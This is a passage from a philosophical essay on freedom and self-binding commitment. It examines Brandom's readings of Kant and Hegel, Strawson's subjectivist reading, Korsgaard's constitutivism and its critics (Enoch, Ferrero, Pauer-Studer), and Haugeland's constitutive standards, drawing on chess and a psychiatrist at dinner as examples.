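This doesn't sound much like freedom, since the woman with the cat seems to have less latitude than the notebook. Philosophers have usually approached free will by asking whether a person could have done otherwise. Many conclude that if earlier causes made her action inevitable, she was not free and so was not responsible. Brandom (2015) points out in *A Spirit of Trust* that Kant argues in the opposite direction, starting with what a person is properly answerable for and counting her as free in doing it. A determinist will want to know why anyone should answer for an inevitable act, and reversing the order of explanation leaves this unexplained.

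Freedom becomes the ability to commit oneself. Brandom explains its value with a comparison suggested by Kant's essay "What Is Enlightenment?". When a young woman comes of age, she can sign contracts for the first time, so she can borrow money, take out a mortgage or start a business. Each of these puts her under obligations she could not take on as a child, and her creditors can take her to court. But nobody would lend her the money if her signature did not bind her. Being able to take on debt gives her more choices in life, even though each debt limits how she can spend her income.

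Part of the comparison does not fit Kant's picture so well. The young woman got the power to make contracts from a legal system that existed before she was born and that other people run, rather than giving it to herself.

Kant's view grew out of a long argument about where obligations come from. The traditional answer was that they come from the commands of a superior, whom subordinates have to obey. Hobbes derived God's right to command from his irresistible power, and Locke derived it from his having created us. Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist, replied that strength alone cannot obligate anyone. The superior must have done the subordinate some special service, or the subordinate must have consented. Leibniz saw that this made the whole approach circular, since a superior would need a right to command, but rights were supposed to come only from a superior's commands.

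Rousseau reconciled freedom with law by having the same people make the law and obey it. According to Brandom, Kant used this idea to distinguish norms from mere forces. Gravity or a robber's pistol can move people whatever their attitude, but a rule has authority over a person only if she acknowledges it. On this view, to be able to bind oneself is the same thing as to be able to be subject to norms.

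This seems to make norms far too easy to escape, since Thompson's man, who does not care about the norms of reason, has apparently not acknowledged them. Brandom's Kant answers that people can acknowledge a norm without meaning to. Whoever makes a claim takes on the responsibilities that go with claiming, and the man made a claim about refugees. He could avoid those responsibilities only by claiming nothing, and Wilfrid Sellars observed that a person can always choose not to speak but then has nothing to say.

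That is a good answer to someone who wants to be believed, but it stretches the idea of acknowledgement a long way, since the man would sincerely deny having undertaken any such commitment. Kant adds further commitments, including one to the dignity of all rational beings. As the list grows, it becomes more open to Berlin's suspicion of people who claim to know what someone else has really willed.

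### Explaining a stranger or translating him

Kant tried to show how people could be subject to both causes and norms by supposing that each of us has a self outside the world of appearances. In *Freedom and Constraint by Norms*, Brandom (1979) finds this too mysterious to explain anything. He looks for the difference between facts and norms in how communities behave.

In a community whose members greet each other by waving, a wave is a correct greeting if the community treats it as one, perhaps by waving back. The community cannot be mistaken about this, though it can be mistaken about distant galaxies, which are what they are regardless of what anyone thinks. Brandom applies the point about waving to language, but only to whether people are using words properly, since a sentence can be good English and still be false.

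Brandom thinks an observer would find it very hard to describe the greeting as a plain fact, by recording which waves people accept and predicting which they will accept next. Practices develop as case law does, so the verdict on a new gesture may depend on which gestures came up earlier and who ruled on them. The community can also depart from its past pattern without making a mistake. And the response that makes a wave correct may be something people can do correctly or incorrectly, such as waving back with proper respect. Then the observer has to describe that practice as well, and perhaps another that it depends on.

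Naturalists think norms are a kind of fact and non-naturalists think they are not, but both assume that any difference between norms and facts must lie in the things themselves. Brandom suggests that it lies in how we treat them. Suppose a stranger makes a certain sound whenever he sees something red. We can explain the sound causally, through his nerves and his training, or we can translate it. If we translate it, we take him to have said that something is red, and we expect him to justify his remarks as we justify ours. A causal explanation can deal with one piece of behaviour at a time, but a translation has to cover a great deal of what he does, because our own practices depend on one another.

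Translating the stranger means treating him as a member of our community, subject to its norms. If freedom is being subject to norms, as Kant thought, then the stranger is free "insofar as he is one of us". Brandom accepts the consequence that no one's freedom is a matter of objective fact.

This result is uncomfortable because slave-owning societies refused to treat many of the people in them as members. Brandom allows that a community may draw its boundaries arbitrarily but denies that it can be wrong about where they lie. An enslaved man who argues for his release would then lack philosophical as well as legal freedom, simply because his owners will not listen.

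Brandom himself worries that too many things would pass the test. We could translate a branch's groan as a complaint of exhaustion, or interpret a record-changer as telling us that the record is over. It is hard to keep translating a tree's noises into sensible speech, but that only makes the translation inconvenient. If freedom is no more than this, it is hard to see why anyone should care about it.

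Brandom therefore turns to Hegel, who complained that Kant had said nothing about the content of the norms. Some norms do far more than others for the people who accept them, and Brandom's main example is language. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that most of the sentences people utter are new. English speakers easily understand "Pack the old wool blanket and the thermos before we leave for the picnic," although quite possibly nobody has said exactly that before.

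Being able to form new sentences lets people form new beliefs and aims. A dog cannot want to prove a theorem or believe that the international monetary system needs reform, and neither can a child who has not yet learned to talk. The child becomes able to have such thoughts by submitting to the norms of a language; she did not already have them and lack only the words. Brandom calls this expressive freedom, and he denies that it comes from loopholes or vagueness in the rules. Once the child can talk, she can take on stricter disciplines, such as those of poetry or law. What she produces may start a practice that others can learn. Hegel calls this process *Bildung*, or cultivation.

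A groaning branch never forms new aims. People who keep forming new aims are so hard to predict from causes that translating what they say and do is usually the only workable way to deal with them. Expressive freedom also helps with the case of the enslaved man, because he can form new thoughts and plans whatever his owners make of them. But this ability seems to be a fact about him, which counts somewhat against Brandom's claim that freedom is never an objective matter.

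### Who settles what a commitment requires

In 1979 Brandom more or less starts from the community's authority, but in *Animating Ideas of Idealism* he argues for it, beginning with a problem in Kant's idea of autonomy. Suppose Jones, who is adding 68 and 57, has bound herself to use "plus" correctly, but she also decides what correct use requires. Then any answer she gives is right, whether it is 125 or 5. As Wittgenstein might have said, whatever seems right to her is right, so she has not bound herself to any law, as autonomy requires (the word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law").

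So it can be up to Jones whether she undertakes a commitment, but what the commitment requires must be at least partly independent of her. In Frege's terms, the force of the commitment, but not its content, depends on her attitude. Kant gets this result by assuming that thinkers already have definite concepts. The woman in the garden decides whether to call the animal a fox, but the concept of a fox determines what would oblige her to withdraw the claim.

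Kant has trouble explaining where concepts come from. He cannot say that people draw them from experience, because he thinks that being aware of something, in the relevant sense, already involves applying a concept to it. An iron pipe that rusts in the rain responds to the wet without being aware of it. Leibniz thought that some ideas are innate, but it is hard to believe that the concepts of cat and mat are. Boghossian's point about the rule for castling raises a similar difficulty.

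Hegel's solution, in Brandom's version, is that other people keep the content of a commitment fixed. A man picks up a coin and says that it is copper. He was free to call it silver, but by calling it copper he has committed himself to its melting at 1084 degrees Celsius and conducting electricity, even if he has never thought about either. Metallurgists know what follows from his claim, and by using a public word he has given them the authority to hold him to it.

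Administering a content is different from making it up. Metallurgists cannot lower the melting point of copper by agreeing on a new figure. *Normative Binding* makes a similar point with the sentence "The cat is on the mat." English speakers determine what the sentence means, but its truth depends on where the cat is, and one person can be right about that when everyone else is wrong. Brandom's 1979 distinction between proper usage and truth was meant to protect this possibility. The distinction is less clear for melting points, because copper's melting point is both part of what the word "copper" commits a speaker to and a fact about copper.

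Hegel called the relation between the speaker and the experts recognition, and he thought it had to be mutual. Brandom illustrates this with chess. A woman who wants to be a good player can decide whose standards matter to her, whether she admires anyone who knows the moves or only grandmasters. But she cannot decide that she meets their standards, because that takes recognition from the players she has chosen to recognise. Under the old theory of obligation, the superior's attitude was enough to bind the subordinate, while Kant thought a person's own attitude was enough to bind them. Hegel requires both parties, although philosophers disagree about whether every commitment needs other people in this way.

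This gives the clerk with his green-ink rule a better standing than he seemed to have. Everyone goes along with meanings that other people have settled, and in 1979 Brandom even described Hegel's kind of freedom as something that "acquiescence" in a community's norms makes possible. A speaker can acquiesce in what his words mean and still take responsibility for what he says with them. When the clerk says that green ink is unacceptable, he owes a reason, and he has only a weak one. On Brandom's account he is still a rational agent, unlike a thermostat, though he does part of a rational agent's job badly.

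### Adorno and the freedom to change a concept

Some critics, drawing on the twentieth-century German philosopher and social critic Theodor W. Adorno, think this division of labour leaves the individual with too little to do. *Freedom, Normativity, and Concepts* (2022) argues that Brandom "unduly conflates freedom and normativity". On Brandom's reading of Kant, a person judges freely by endorsing a conceptual norm. The paper replies that a person's freedom also consists in determining or creating the content of concepts. O'Connor makes a related complaint about Robert Pippin and Axel Honneth, two other philosophers influenced by Hegel. He argues that if people are agents only through recognition that institutions sustain, there is no place for reasoning that aims to free them from the established order. He prefers Adorno's idea of autonomy as resistance.

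Russon (2020), in *Desire, Recognition, and Freedom in Brandom, A Spirit of Trust*, is more sympathetic. He finds Brandom's analysis of recognition compelling but thinks Brandom overlooks something distinctive in what Hegel calls "the Freedom of Self-Consciousness".

To see why the complaint matters, suppose a wife in England before 1870 said that her husband had stolen her wages. By law, her wages belonged to him, so her neighbours could have told her that she was misusing the word, since a man cannot steal what is already his. If other people administer the content of "steal", the neighbours seem to have been right.

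Brandom has several replies. He never held that all constraint by norms makes people fully free. In the 1979 paper he follows Hegel in contrasting the freedom of the artist with that of the peasant or the "worthy Pietist", who merely live by their community's norms. He also holds that political constraint is illegitimate unless it serves the expressive freedom of the people under it, though he admits that this doesn't settle how to weigh one kind of freedom against another. *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism* defends the thesis that concepts get their content from their use. If so, speakers help to shape their concepts whenever they apply them.

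Mathematics offers examples of such changes. Descartes dismissed the square roots of negative numbers as imaginary. In Thompson's telling, later mathematicians could have kept treating anyone who used them as incompetent, but they came to accept *i* as a solution of x² = −1 and held people who used it to the consequences, such as (5*i*)² = −25. The concept of a triangle changed too. On a globe, the equator and the lines of longitude through Dublin and Winnipeg form a triangle whose angles add up to about three right angles, which Euclid's geometry does not allow. Geometers who accept such triangles have bound themselves to different consequences from those of Euclid's geometry.

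These cases show that people can change the norms they have accepted, so O'Connor's complaint does not fully apply to Brandom. But they do not show that a reformer can be right before others agree with her. The English wife meant that her husband was stealing, not that her neighbours might one day use "steal" differently. Brandom could reply that she was holding her neighbours to their own concept, since in any other case they would have agreed that taking what someone else has earned is theft. That defence works if the old norms already provide grounds for criticising them. It is harder to make for a reformer who needs a new concept, and there the Adornian criticism still has force.

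### Lucia's button

In *Freedom and Commitment*, Galen Strawson (2026) finds a different theory of freedom in Kant. He suggests that for Kant, people are free partly because they cannot help believing that they are. Strawson uses "commitment" to mean an inescapable belief of this kind, whereas Brandom uses it to mean something a person undertakes.

Believing something can help to make it true. Strawson imagines a prize draw in which the winners are those who hold a prime-numbered ticket and also believe that they have won. It is also arguable that nobody makes a promise without believing that she is making one. He calls a theory Subjectivist if it holds that a person's belief in something, such as her promise or her freedom, is part of what its existence consists in. Such a theory does not imply that promises or freedom are imaginary.

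Strawson cites two claims from the *Groundwork* as evidence. Kant says that a being that believes it has a will distinct from mere desire must presuppose that it is free. He also says that a being that can act only under the idea of freedom is for that very reason really free "in a practical respect". Together, these claims imply that any being that believes it has such a will is free, at least where action is concerned. Strawson does not think this qualification weakens the conclusion, because action is what people care about when they ask whether they are free.

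Strawson tries to make the idea plausible with a case. Lucia has twenty minutes to decide whether to press a button. The two options have momentously different but finely balanced consequences, and nothing constrains her. Even if she believes in determinism and knows that she will later be able to say her choice was determined, it seems to her now that the choice is hers and that she cannot escape it. Luke faces the same button but has no conception of himself as free. Strawson thinks that Luke cannot be free in the ordinary strong sense, so believing oneself free is at least necessary for freedom. It is not sufficient for everyone, since a man under hypnosis might believe that he could choose either way when he could not.

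Lucia's case includes nothing about morality. Kant thought that people learn of their freedom only through their awareness of the moral law. Strawson rejects this and argues that our non-moral choices are as free as our moral ones. A being with no moral ideas could be as free in its non-moral choices as we are in ours, and therefore as free as we are overall, because an action is free if it is truly up to the agent, whatever its moral importance.

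Strawson is careful about how much of this he attributes to Kant. He sets aside Kant's other conception of freedom, on which only choices that accord with reason are truly free, and he grants that other passages support other readings. He also calls the Subjectivist idea paradoxical. Kant's explanation of the phrase "in a practical respect" gives a further reason for caution. He says that the laws that go with freedom hold for such a being just as if its will had been shown to be free in itself. The passage is then about which laws bind Lucia, which suits Brandom's reading better than Strawson's.

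The two readings overlap, since Brandom's Kant also thinks people acquire responsibilities partly by taking themselves to have them, and promising is a natural example for both philosophers. They differ over what a person has to believe about herself. Lucia believes her choice is open, while Brandom's judger takes herself to be answerable for what she thinks and does. Someone could have a vivid sense of open choice without thinking she owed anyone a reason.

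Brandom can accept much of Strawson's argument about morality, because his Kant finds autonomy in all judgement, not just moral judgement. Even if Lucia had no moral ideas, she would have to work out what would follow from pressing the button and abandon any plan that conflicted with it. He and Strawson disagree about a community of such people. Brandom's Kant holds that whoever treats others as thinkers has implicitly accepted that she must not use their thinking merely as a means to her own ends. Strawson sees no logical difficulty in a whole community of self-conscious agents who have no grasp of moral notions. If he is right, people could bind themselves to the norms of reasoning, and hold one another to them, without being bound by morality.

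## Korsgaard: does holding to standards make someone an agent?

Korsgaard argues that nobody can act without holding to some standard, and that anyone who holds to one must in the end value human beings as such. If she is right, Strawson's community of agents with no grasp of morality has committed itself to morality without noticing. She set out this argument in her 1992 Tanner Lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, and developed it in a later book about how people make themselves into agents. Her view is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind agents because holding to them is part of what it is to be an agent.

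### A psychiatrist at dinner

Suppose a psychiatrist at a dinner party badly wants to tell a funny story about one of his patients. A dog with an equally strong urge to bark would bark, because Korsgaard thinks an animal's attention stays on the world and its desires determine what it does. The psychiatrist can consider the urge itself and ask whether it gives him a reason to speak. He decides that a psychiatrist does not betray a patient's confidence, and he keeps quiet.

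Korsgaard's argument generalises from cases like this:

1. People can step back from their desires, so wanting to do something does not settle whether to do it.
2. Someone who has stepped back needs a reason to act, and a desire gives him one only if he endorses acting on it.
3. He decides what to endorse by consulting a practical identity, a description under which he values himself, such as psychiatrist, friend or parent.
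4. He can give up any particular identity of this kind.
5. He cannot give up all of them and still act, because he is a human being, an animal that needs reasons.
6. His particular identities therefore matter only if it matters that animals like him have something to live by. So if he is to act at all, he must value his own humanity.

To get from reasons to identities, Korsgaard uses Kant's account of the free will. A free will cannot take its law from outside, but until it has a law, it has no reason to choose one law over another. Kant's solution is the categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will to be laws. On Korsgaard's reading, this means a person must have some law, but it does not yet determine which. A man who counts every passing desire as a reason has the law of a "wanton", a term she takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. An egoist's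 law covers the interests of his whole life. Only someone who sees himself as a member of a community of all rational beings has the moral law. The law a person lives by depends on how he thinks of himself.

Korsgaard thinks a person's obligations come from what his identity rules out. People say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that", and she takes the remark almost literally. Someone who betrays the identity that matters most to him can no longer see his life as worth living, which she thinks is as bad as being dead or worse.

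Korsgaard's observation that we can step back from our desires is hard to dispute. Most psychiatrists usually keep quiet about their patients at dinner out of habit, but they could ask themselves why, and Korsgaard needs only that. It is less clear that endorsing a desire turns it into a reason. Telling the story would humiliate the patient, which seems to be a reason not to tell it whatever the psychiatrist endorses. Perhaps he discovers reasons by reflecting rather than creating them.

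Korsgaard goes some way towards accepting this. She borrows Plato's example of a man looking after someone else's weapon. He can rightly keep his own weapon because he wants it, and he can rightly refuse to return the other because its owner has gone mad and might hurt someone. But it would be wrong to refuse just because he wants it. The principle behind that refusal shares its act, keeping someone else's weapon, with one good principle, and its purpose, having a weapon he wants, with the other. The fault must therefore lie in how the act and the purpose fit together. Korsgaard concludes that a good principle is good because of its internal structure, and that realism, the view that there are truths about reasons for us to get right, is correct in that sense. But she insists that we find out whether a principle has this structure by asking whether we can will it as a law.

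A more practical difficulty with deriving obligations from identity is that an obligation can outlast the identity. The psychiatrist can retire and stop thinking of himself as a psychiatrist, but he still owes his former patients confidentiality. Korsgaard could say that he owes it to them as a fellow human being. But then his professional identity never explained the whole duty, and her account depends heavily on the argument about humanity.

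### What nobody can give up

Crowell objects to that argument. He thinks that even if people are animals that need reasons, nothing follows from that fact about what they ought to value. When Korsgaard concludes that they *must* value their humanity to care about anything, the "must" states a condition of caring, not an obligation. People must also breathe to care about anything, but they have no duty to value breathing for its own sake. Crowell prefers Heidegger's account, which starts from a person's concern with who he is to be.

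Korsgaard means the argument to work from the point of view of someone deciding what to do. She compares him to a communitarian, who holds that people need ties to a particular family, place or tradition. Once the communitarian defends his own ties by saying that everyone needs them, he is arguing on behalf of human beings in general as well as his village. The psychiatrist is in a similar position when he realises that he needs some identity because of the kind of animal he is. He can ask whether it matters that such animals live up to their identities, but if he says no, he undermines all his other reasons too.

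This argument is better than the one Crowell attacks, but it proves less than Korsgaard wants. A psychiatrist who answered no might be unable to go on. That gives him a strong motive to answer yes, but it does not make yes the true answer. Korsgaard also takes from Kant the argument that things are important because they are important to us, so we must take ourselves to be important. This has a similar gap. A rare stamp may be valuable only because collectors want it, but it does not follow that their wanting it is valuable.

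Even if the psychiatrist has to value his own humanity, an egoist will say that the patient's humanity gives reasons only to the patient. Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone cannot refute the egoist, and turns to Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. A language that only one person could understand would have no standard for whether its words were used correctly. She thinks reasons are public in the same way. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will probably feel that you owe the caller an excuse, such as being late for an appointment.

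In her more serious example, someone torments a stranger, who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor realises that he would resent it and would think the other person obliged to stop. If he sees himself as one person among others, he must admit that he is obliged to stop too. Korsgaard thinks he cannot avoid seeing himself this way, because in hearing the stranger's words as words he has acknowledged that the stranger is someone.

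But torturers understand their victims' pleas. Korsgaard adds in a footnote that, strictly speaking, other people's demands are candidates for reasons, and a candidate can be rejected. She has a good case that the tormentor cannot treat the plea as mere noise. To show that he must stop, she also needs him to accept that his victim's standing equals his own, and understanding the plea does not seem to require that.

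### The Mafioso

G. A. Cohen, commenting on Korsgaard's lectures, asked about a man whose practical identity is being a Mafioso. He lives by a code of strength and honour that sometimes requires him to kill, but he feels an urge to let a victim go. The psychiatrist resisted his urge to gossip because of who he was, and by the same reasoning the Mafioso should resist his urge to be merciful. Cohen also doubted whether a law binds a person who can repeal it, but the Mafioso raises a separate problem because he may not want to repeal his code.

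As Velleman (2020) reports in *Self to Self*, Korsgaard says that the Mafioso's obligations are real, not just psychologically real, because endorsement is what gives an obligation its force. She refuses the "easy way out" of replying that he merely feels obliged. But she also says that if he asked himself why it matters to be strong and honourable, he would find that the answer depends on the value of his humanity. If her other arguments work, this commits him to valuing everyone's humanity, and so to giving up life as a Mafioso.

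Velleman argues that this answer concedes a great deal. Suppose the Mafioso is already pointing his gun. His identity gives him a reason to shoot, and although his humanity gives him a reason to stop being a Mafioso, he has no time to reason his way out of that life. So he may have most reason to kill, and his irrationality lies in being someone who has such reasons. In Kant's own theory, the decision to kill is itself irrational, because whoever makes it must also will a universal law of killing, which involves a contradiction. Korsgaard's Mafioso, by contrast, adopted his principle years ago and does not have to will it again with each murder.

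Velleman concludes that in Korsgaard's version of Kant's ethics, an immoral act can be rational. The Mafioso's murder is wrong even if it is what he has most reason to do. Velleman thinks this makes the theory easier to defend, since critics can no longer object that some hardened villains have no reason to behave better. He adds that the Mafioso might still drop his gun and walk away. This would not be irrational, though it would go beyond what reason demands of him as he is.

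Korsgaard might resist Velleman's conclusion by saying that the value of humanity counts against each killing directly. If the Mafioso's code gets its authority from the value of humanity, it is odd for the code to keep that authority when it requires him to kill a human being. But this defence assumes that valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing his victim's, which Korsgaard has not securely established.

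The Mafioso is a weaker objection to Korsgaard's view of agency than to her view of morality. He holds himself to a standard even when he would rather not, so he passes her test for being an agent, and few people would deny that he is one. His case shows that a person can bind himself to a terrible standard.

### Making oneself by acting

In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard (2009) turns from what agents must value to what makes them agents. The psychiatrist's desires conflict. If the strongest simply won, his mouth would open and the story would come out, but it would be hard to say that *he* had done anything. For the telling to be his action, it must come from him as a whole and not just from one of his desires. Korsgaard thinks he becomes a whole by choosing on principle, and that before then there are desires and a body but no agent. Cummiskey (2011) puts the idea in terms of practical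 identity, saying that people act from the identities they have, and by doing so affirm those identities and constitute themselves.

The psychiatrist seems to have to exist already in order to create himself. Korsgaard calls this the paradox of self-constitution, and answers it by comparing people with other living things. A giraffe constantly makes itself into a giraffe by eating leaves that become part of its body, and no finished giraffe has to exist first. The comparison makes self-constitution less mysterious. But a giraffe does this without holding itself to a principle, so Korsgaard still has to explain why people need principles to do it.

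Her explanation is an argument against what she calls particularistic willing, which means acting for a reason that applies only on this occasion. Suppose the psychiatrist tells the story for a reason that he takes to hold just this once, and treats each later impulse the same way. Korsgaard argues that nothing would then distinguish his will from whichever impulse was moving him, and he would be merely the place where the impulses occurred. To make up his mind, he has to take his reason to hold in similar cases. He may change his mind later, but he needs a reason for that too.

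*Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (Pauer-Studer 2017) explains how Korsgaard moves from there to the categorical imperative. If willing has to be general, a person must will his principle as a universal law, so he must meet this standard to act at all. Korsgaard compares the categorical imperative to basic logic. Someone who refused ever to make inferences like the one from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the road is wet" to "the road is wet" would have a heap of unrelated beliefs rather than a mind.

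Korsgaard seems right that reasons generalise, but a psychiatrist could live by the general principle "I will tell every funny story I know about my patients". Graves (2020), in *Responsibility and the Unity of Self*, makes the same point about a dishonest man who deceives with complete consistency and has removed every conflict among his commitments. Graves thinks that neither Korsgaard's demand for unity nor Brandom's similar demand on judgement can explain moral obligation on its own.

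Korsgaard's treatment of the wanton raises a different problem. She says that a person who follows every whim treats the desire of the moment as a reason, and so has committed himself to a principle. If that is enough, everyone who acts holds to a principle, however he behaves. A critic who prefers dispositions could then say that this person tends to do whatever he feels like doing, and it isn't obvious what talk of a principle would add. The principle makes a difference only if he can fall short of it.

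### A house with a leaking roof

The ability to break one's own principles is hard to explain if principles are what make someone an agent. Someone who broke them would apparently stop being an agent, so we could not blame him. But a principle that nobody could break would only describe what people do, as physical laws describe a planet's orbit, and would not be a norm.

Korsgaard compares a bad action to a badly built house, which is still a house. Houses exist to give shelter, and something is a house because its walls and roof fit together in a way that keeps out the weather. If the builder leaves gaps between the tiles, the roof will leak, which is a fault because houses are meant to keep people dry. If he never puts up walls or a roof, he has only a pile of bricks. So the same standard determines both whether something is a house and how good a house it is. Korsgaard calls such standards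 constitutive. She thinks that agency, like shelter, comes in degrees, so a bad action still unifies the person who performs it, but does so badly.

The house example shows how a thing can violate the standard that makes it what it is, but not that wickedness is a kind of disunity. Pauer-Studer points out that people often pursue evil ends with careful planning. An embezzler who keeps two sets of accounts for twenty years and never loses his nerve seems more unified than a kind man who forgets his appointments.

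Korsgaard's reply draws on Plato, who compared badly governed souls to badly governed cities. A person may be ruled by honour, prudence, his whims or a single obsession, and in each case he has a law, though the wrong one. He may also let another person's will rule him, which she counts as a poor form of autonomy. This fairly describes the clerk who rejects green ink because the office always has. On Korsgaard's account he is still an agent, though a defective one, just as a leaky house is still a house.

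Pauer-Studer thinks this reply conflicts with Korsgaard's defence of morality. If someone can freely live by an obsession, then the law of a free will is not the moral law, and being free does not commit him to morality. Korsgaard could appeal to the distinction she drew in her lectures between having some law and having the moral law, since the obsessive has a law but not the moral one. But to call his law the wrong one, she would need the argument about humanity again, because the need for unity alone does not rule it out.

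Pauer-Studer's solution is to treat the categorical imperative as constitutive of morality, not of agency. If a chess player once moves a pawn sideways, his opponent corrects him and the game goes on. If he keeps doing it, he is no longer playing chess. Similarly, a person who tells a lie has broken a moral rule, while a person who rejects the whole practice of justifying himself to others risks his identity as a *moral* agent. He can still plan, choose and act. On this view a villain can be a competent agent, but he can also sensibly ask why he should take part in morality at all, just as he might ask why he should play chess. Korsgaard had hoped to show that he could not sensibly ask this.

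### Why be an agent?

David Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, asks why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines someone who accepts everything Korsgaard says about agents but does not care to be one. This person is content to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but does not aim to constitute himself. If Korsgaard refuses to call what he does action, he will call it "shmaction". The rules of chess bind only people who have some reason to play chess, and the rules themselves cannot supply that reason. If agency is like chess, its standards bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that reason must come from somewhere else.

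Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, develops a reply that he credits partly to Velleman. A chess player can leave the board and consider whether the game is worth playing, but nobody can leave agency to consider whether it is worthwhile, because considering it means asking for reasons and weighing them, which is what agents do. Agency also includes every other activity, even starting a game of chess or giving one up. People can suspend their agency, for instance by taking a sleeping pill, but someone who decides to take one has weighed the matter and found the means to his end. There could also be creatures wholly indifferent to reasons. If one happened to utter Enoch's speech, it would no more be challenging anyone than a parrot trained to recite it would.

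Enoch replies that a person who cannot leave the game may still play it half-heartedly and under protest, without accepting its aims as his own. Someone forced to play chess at gunpoint might make every move correctly without trying to win. Ferrero answers that this man is only pretending to play chess, and that nobody can merely pretend to be an agent, because pretending is itself an intentional action. Enoch also objects that the appeal to inescapability shows at most that the sceptic about norms cannot exist, not that he is wrong. Ferrero accepts that the appeal disarms this sceptic without refuting him. But constitutivists can still try to refute sceptics who argue from inside agency, and he thinks many people should find this combination reasonably satisfactory.

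His reply works well for agency as he defines it, the capacity to act on reasons and to ask for and give them. But he leaves aside whether anyone can derive substantive norms from agency in this sense, and Korsgaard needs agents to aim at unifying themselves. A woman might give reasons for what she does, listen to objections and sometimes change her mind, but not care whether her life is unified. She is an agent by his definition, yet if she asks why she should care, telling her that she already exchanges reasons does not answer her question. Korsgaard could say that the woman is unifying herself whether she cares or not, but that would be the minimal kind of unity that the embezzler has too.

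*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. A similar claim is plausible about fathers, since a man who had no good reason to become one still has reasons to feed his child. But we were already confident that fathers have such reasons, whereas Korsgaard has to show that agency gives people reasons, and which ones.

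Twenty years after Enoch's paper, philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has answered it. Some critics accept that an agent cannot coherently argue for giving up agency, but think this does not deal with a shmagent who has never been an agent and is considering whether to become one. Some defenders say that agency is worth having, but then they rely partly on its value to explain what its nature was supposed to explain, and they have to say how much weight to give that value. Others have used Enoch's objection against the claim that the nature of belief and intention explains why people should keep their beliefs and intentions consistent. In a later chapter, *Constitutivism*, Enoch discusses a newer theory by the philosopher Michael Smith, who hopes to avoid the difficulties of earlier versions.

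### Being subject to a standard and imposing one

Even if all of Korsgaard's replies succeeded, they would show only that agents are subject to certain standards, not that agents impose those standards on themselves. A house is subject to the standard of keeping out the rain without imposing it on itself. Similarly, if nobody can act without some consistency, the psychiatrist has to be consistent whether or not he ever undertook to be. The more inescapable the standard is, the less it looks like something he took on freely.

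Korsgaard's case for the stronger claim relies on a distinction between power and authority that she takes from the eighteenth-century English bishop and philosopher Joseph Butler. Suppose the psychiatrist resolves to keep quiet but blurts out the story after his third glass of wine. His resolution lacked the power to stop him, but he feels guilty afterwards because he accepts that it had authority over him. Korsgaard describes this as a relation between two sides of one person, in which the acting self concedes the right to govern to the thinking self. She concludes that Hobbes and Pufendorf were right to trace obligation to a lawgiver, but that the lawgiver is one's own mind and will.

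This is a good account of what it is like to break a resolution. It explains how the psychiatrist can be at fault by his own standards even if nobody else at the table minds. But his guilt is equally good evidence that he recognised a duty he already had. People also feel guilty about breaking rules they did not make, and a patient who heard about the dinner would not think the psychiatrist's resolution made the gossip wrong.

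Self-imposed standards also raise the problem of where they could start. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, argues that if people are the ultimate source of the norms that bind them, their lawgiving becomes arbitrary, and that Korsgaard cannot justify the standards people use to choose between identities. A young man deciding whether to join the Mafia needs a standard for judging that life. If he imposed that standard on himself, he could apparently have imposed one that favoured the Mafia. If he did not impose it, he is bound by at least one standard he did not make.

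Korsgaard would say that he should judge the Mafia by the value of humanity. But she also says that being human is not an identity he chose or could conceivably reject. This makes the standard less arbitrary, but he can hardly have imposed it on himself as he might impose a professional code. He may endorse it, but it applied to him before he did, just as a proof is sound before the geometer reads it. The psychiatrist did take on the standards of psychiatry, and could have become a plumber instead, but he was already an agent when he applied to medical school.

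## Haugeland: taking a stand on what things must be like

In "Truth and Rule-Following", the long essay that ends his 1998 book *Having Thought*, Haugeland argues that nobody could be right or wrong about things unless people insisted on standards that things must meet to be, for example, rooks or planets at all. His account of commitment is a more promising case of free self-binding than Korsgaard's, in which the standards are ones that people must meet to be agents and apply whether they like it or not. Nobody has to play chess or study the planets, so a person who commits herself to either could have declined.

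Haugeland wants to explain how healthy people who all agree can still be wrong, which he thinks neither biology nor custom can explain. A community decides what counts as a proper greeting, but everyone in it can be wrong about a planet. He considers a theory of objectivity fatally flawed if it cannot make sense of this.

### Players and pieces

Some rules of chess are regulations about what players may do. Players take turns, move one piece at a time, and in a tournament must move a piece they have touched. Other rules are about the pieces, such as the rule that a rook moves any number of empty squares along a row or column. Haugeland calls these constitutive standards, meaning standards that things must meet to count as belonging to a domain at all. Someone who moves out of turn has broken a regulation but is still a player. A wooden castle on a mantelpiece is not a rook, because it has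 no place in any game, but a salt cellar can be one if players use it to replace a missing rook and move it as they would a rook.

Some of these standards are not in the rulebook. No rule requires that a rook stay where the players put it, or that a bishop not vanish overnight, but nobody could play chess with pieces that moved by themselves.

Korsgaard's constitutive standards allow a thing to be a bad example of its kind, as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. Haugeland's standards are stricter, since a piece that really moved like a bishop would not be even a bad rook.

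A chess player needs what Haugeland calls mundane skills, such as the ability to recognise pieces, tell a diagonal from a straight line, and see that a king is in check. She also needs constitutive skills, which let her tell whether what she has recognised meets the game's standards. Each kind of skill depends on the other. A player cannot tell whether a rook has moved legally unless she can spot the rook. And a toddler who puts all the castle-shaped pieces in one box is sorting shapes rather than recognising rooks, because he doesn't know what a rook may do.

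Haugeland appeals to skills because formulas would start the regress that Jones met when she tried to explain what she meant by "count". Toribio notes that Haugeland follows Wittgenstein in concluding that some rule-following must be basic. An experienced player sees that a move is illegal much as she sees that a picture is crooked, without reciting a rule to herself.

This partly answers Boghossian's difficulty with the rule for castling, that a player must already have thoughts about the pieces before she can follow it. For Haugeland, a player becomes able to think about rooks and to hold them to a standard at the same time. But a child learning chess can already think about bits of wood and coloured squares. Haugeland replies that ordinary things have constitutive standards too. If something seemed to pop in and out of existence, or changed its character depending on who was looking, we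 would normally conclude that it was not real. He may well be right, but this makes the commitment look less free, because nobody decides in infancy to insist that things last, in the way a person can decide to take up chess.

### A rook on the wrong square

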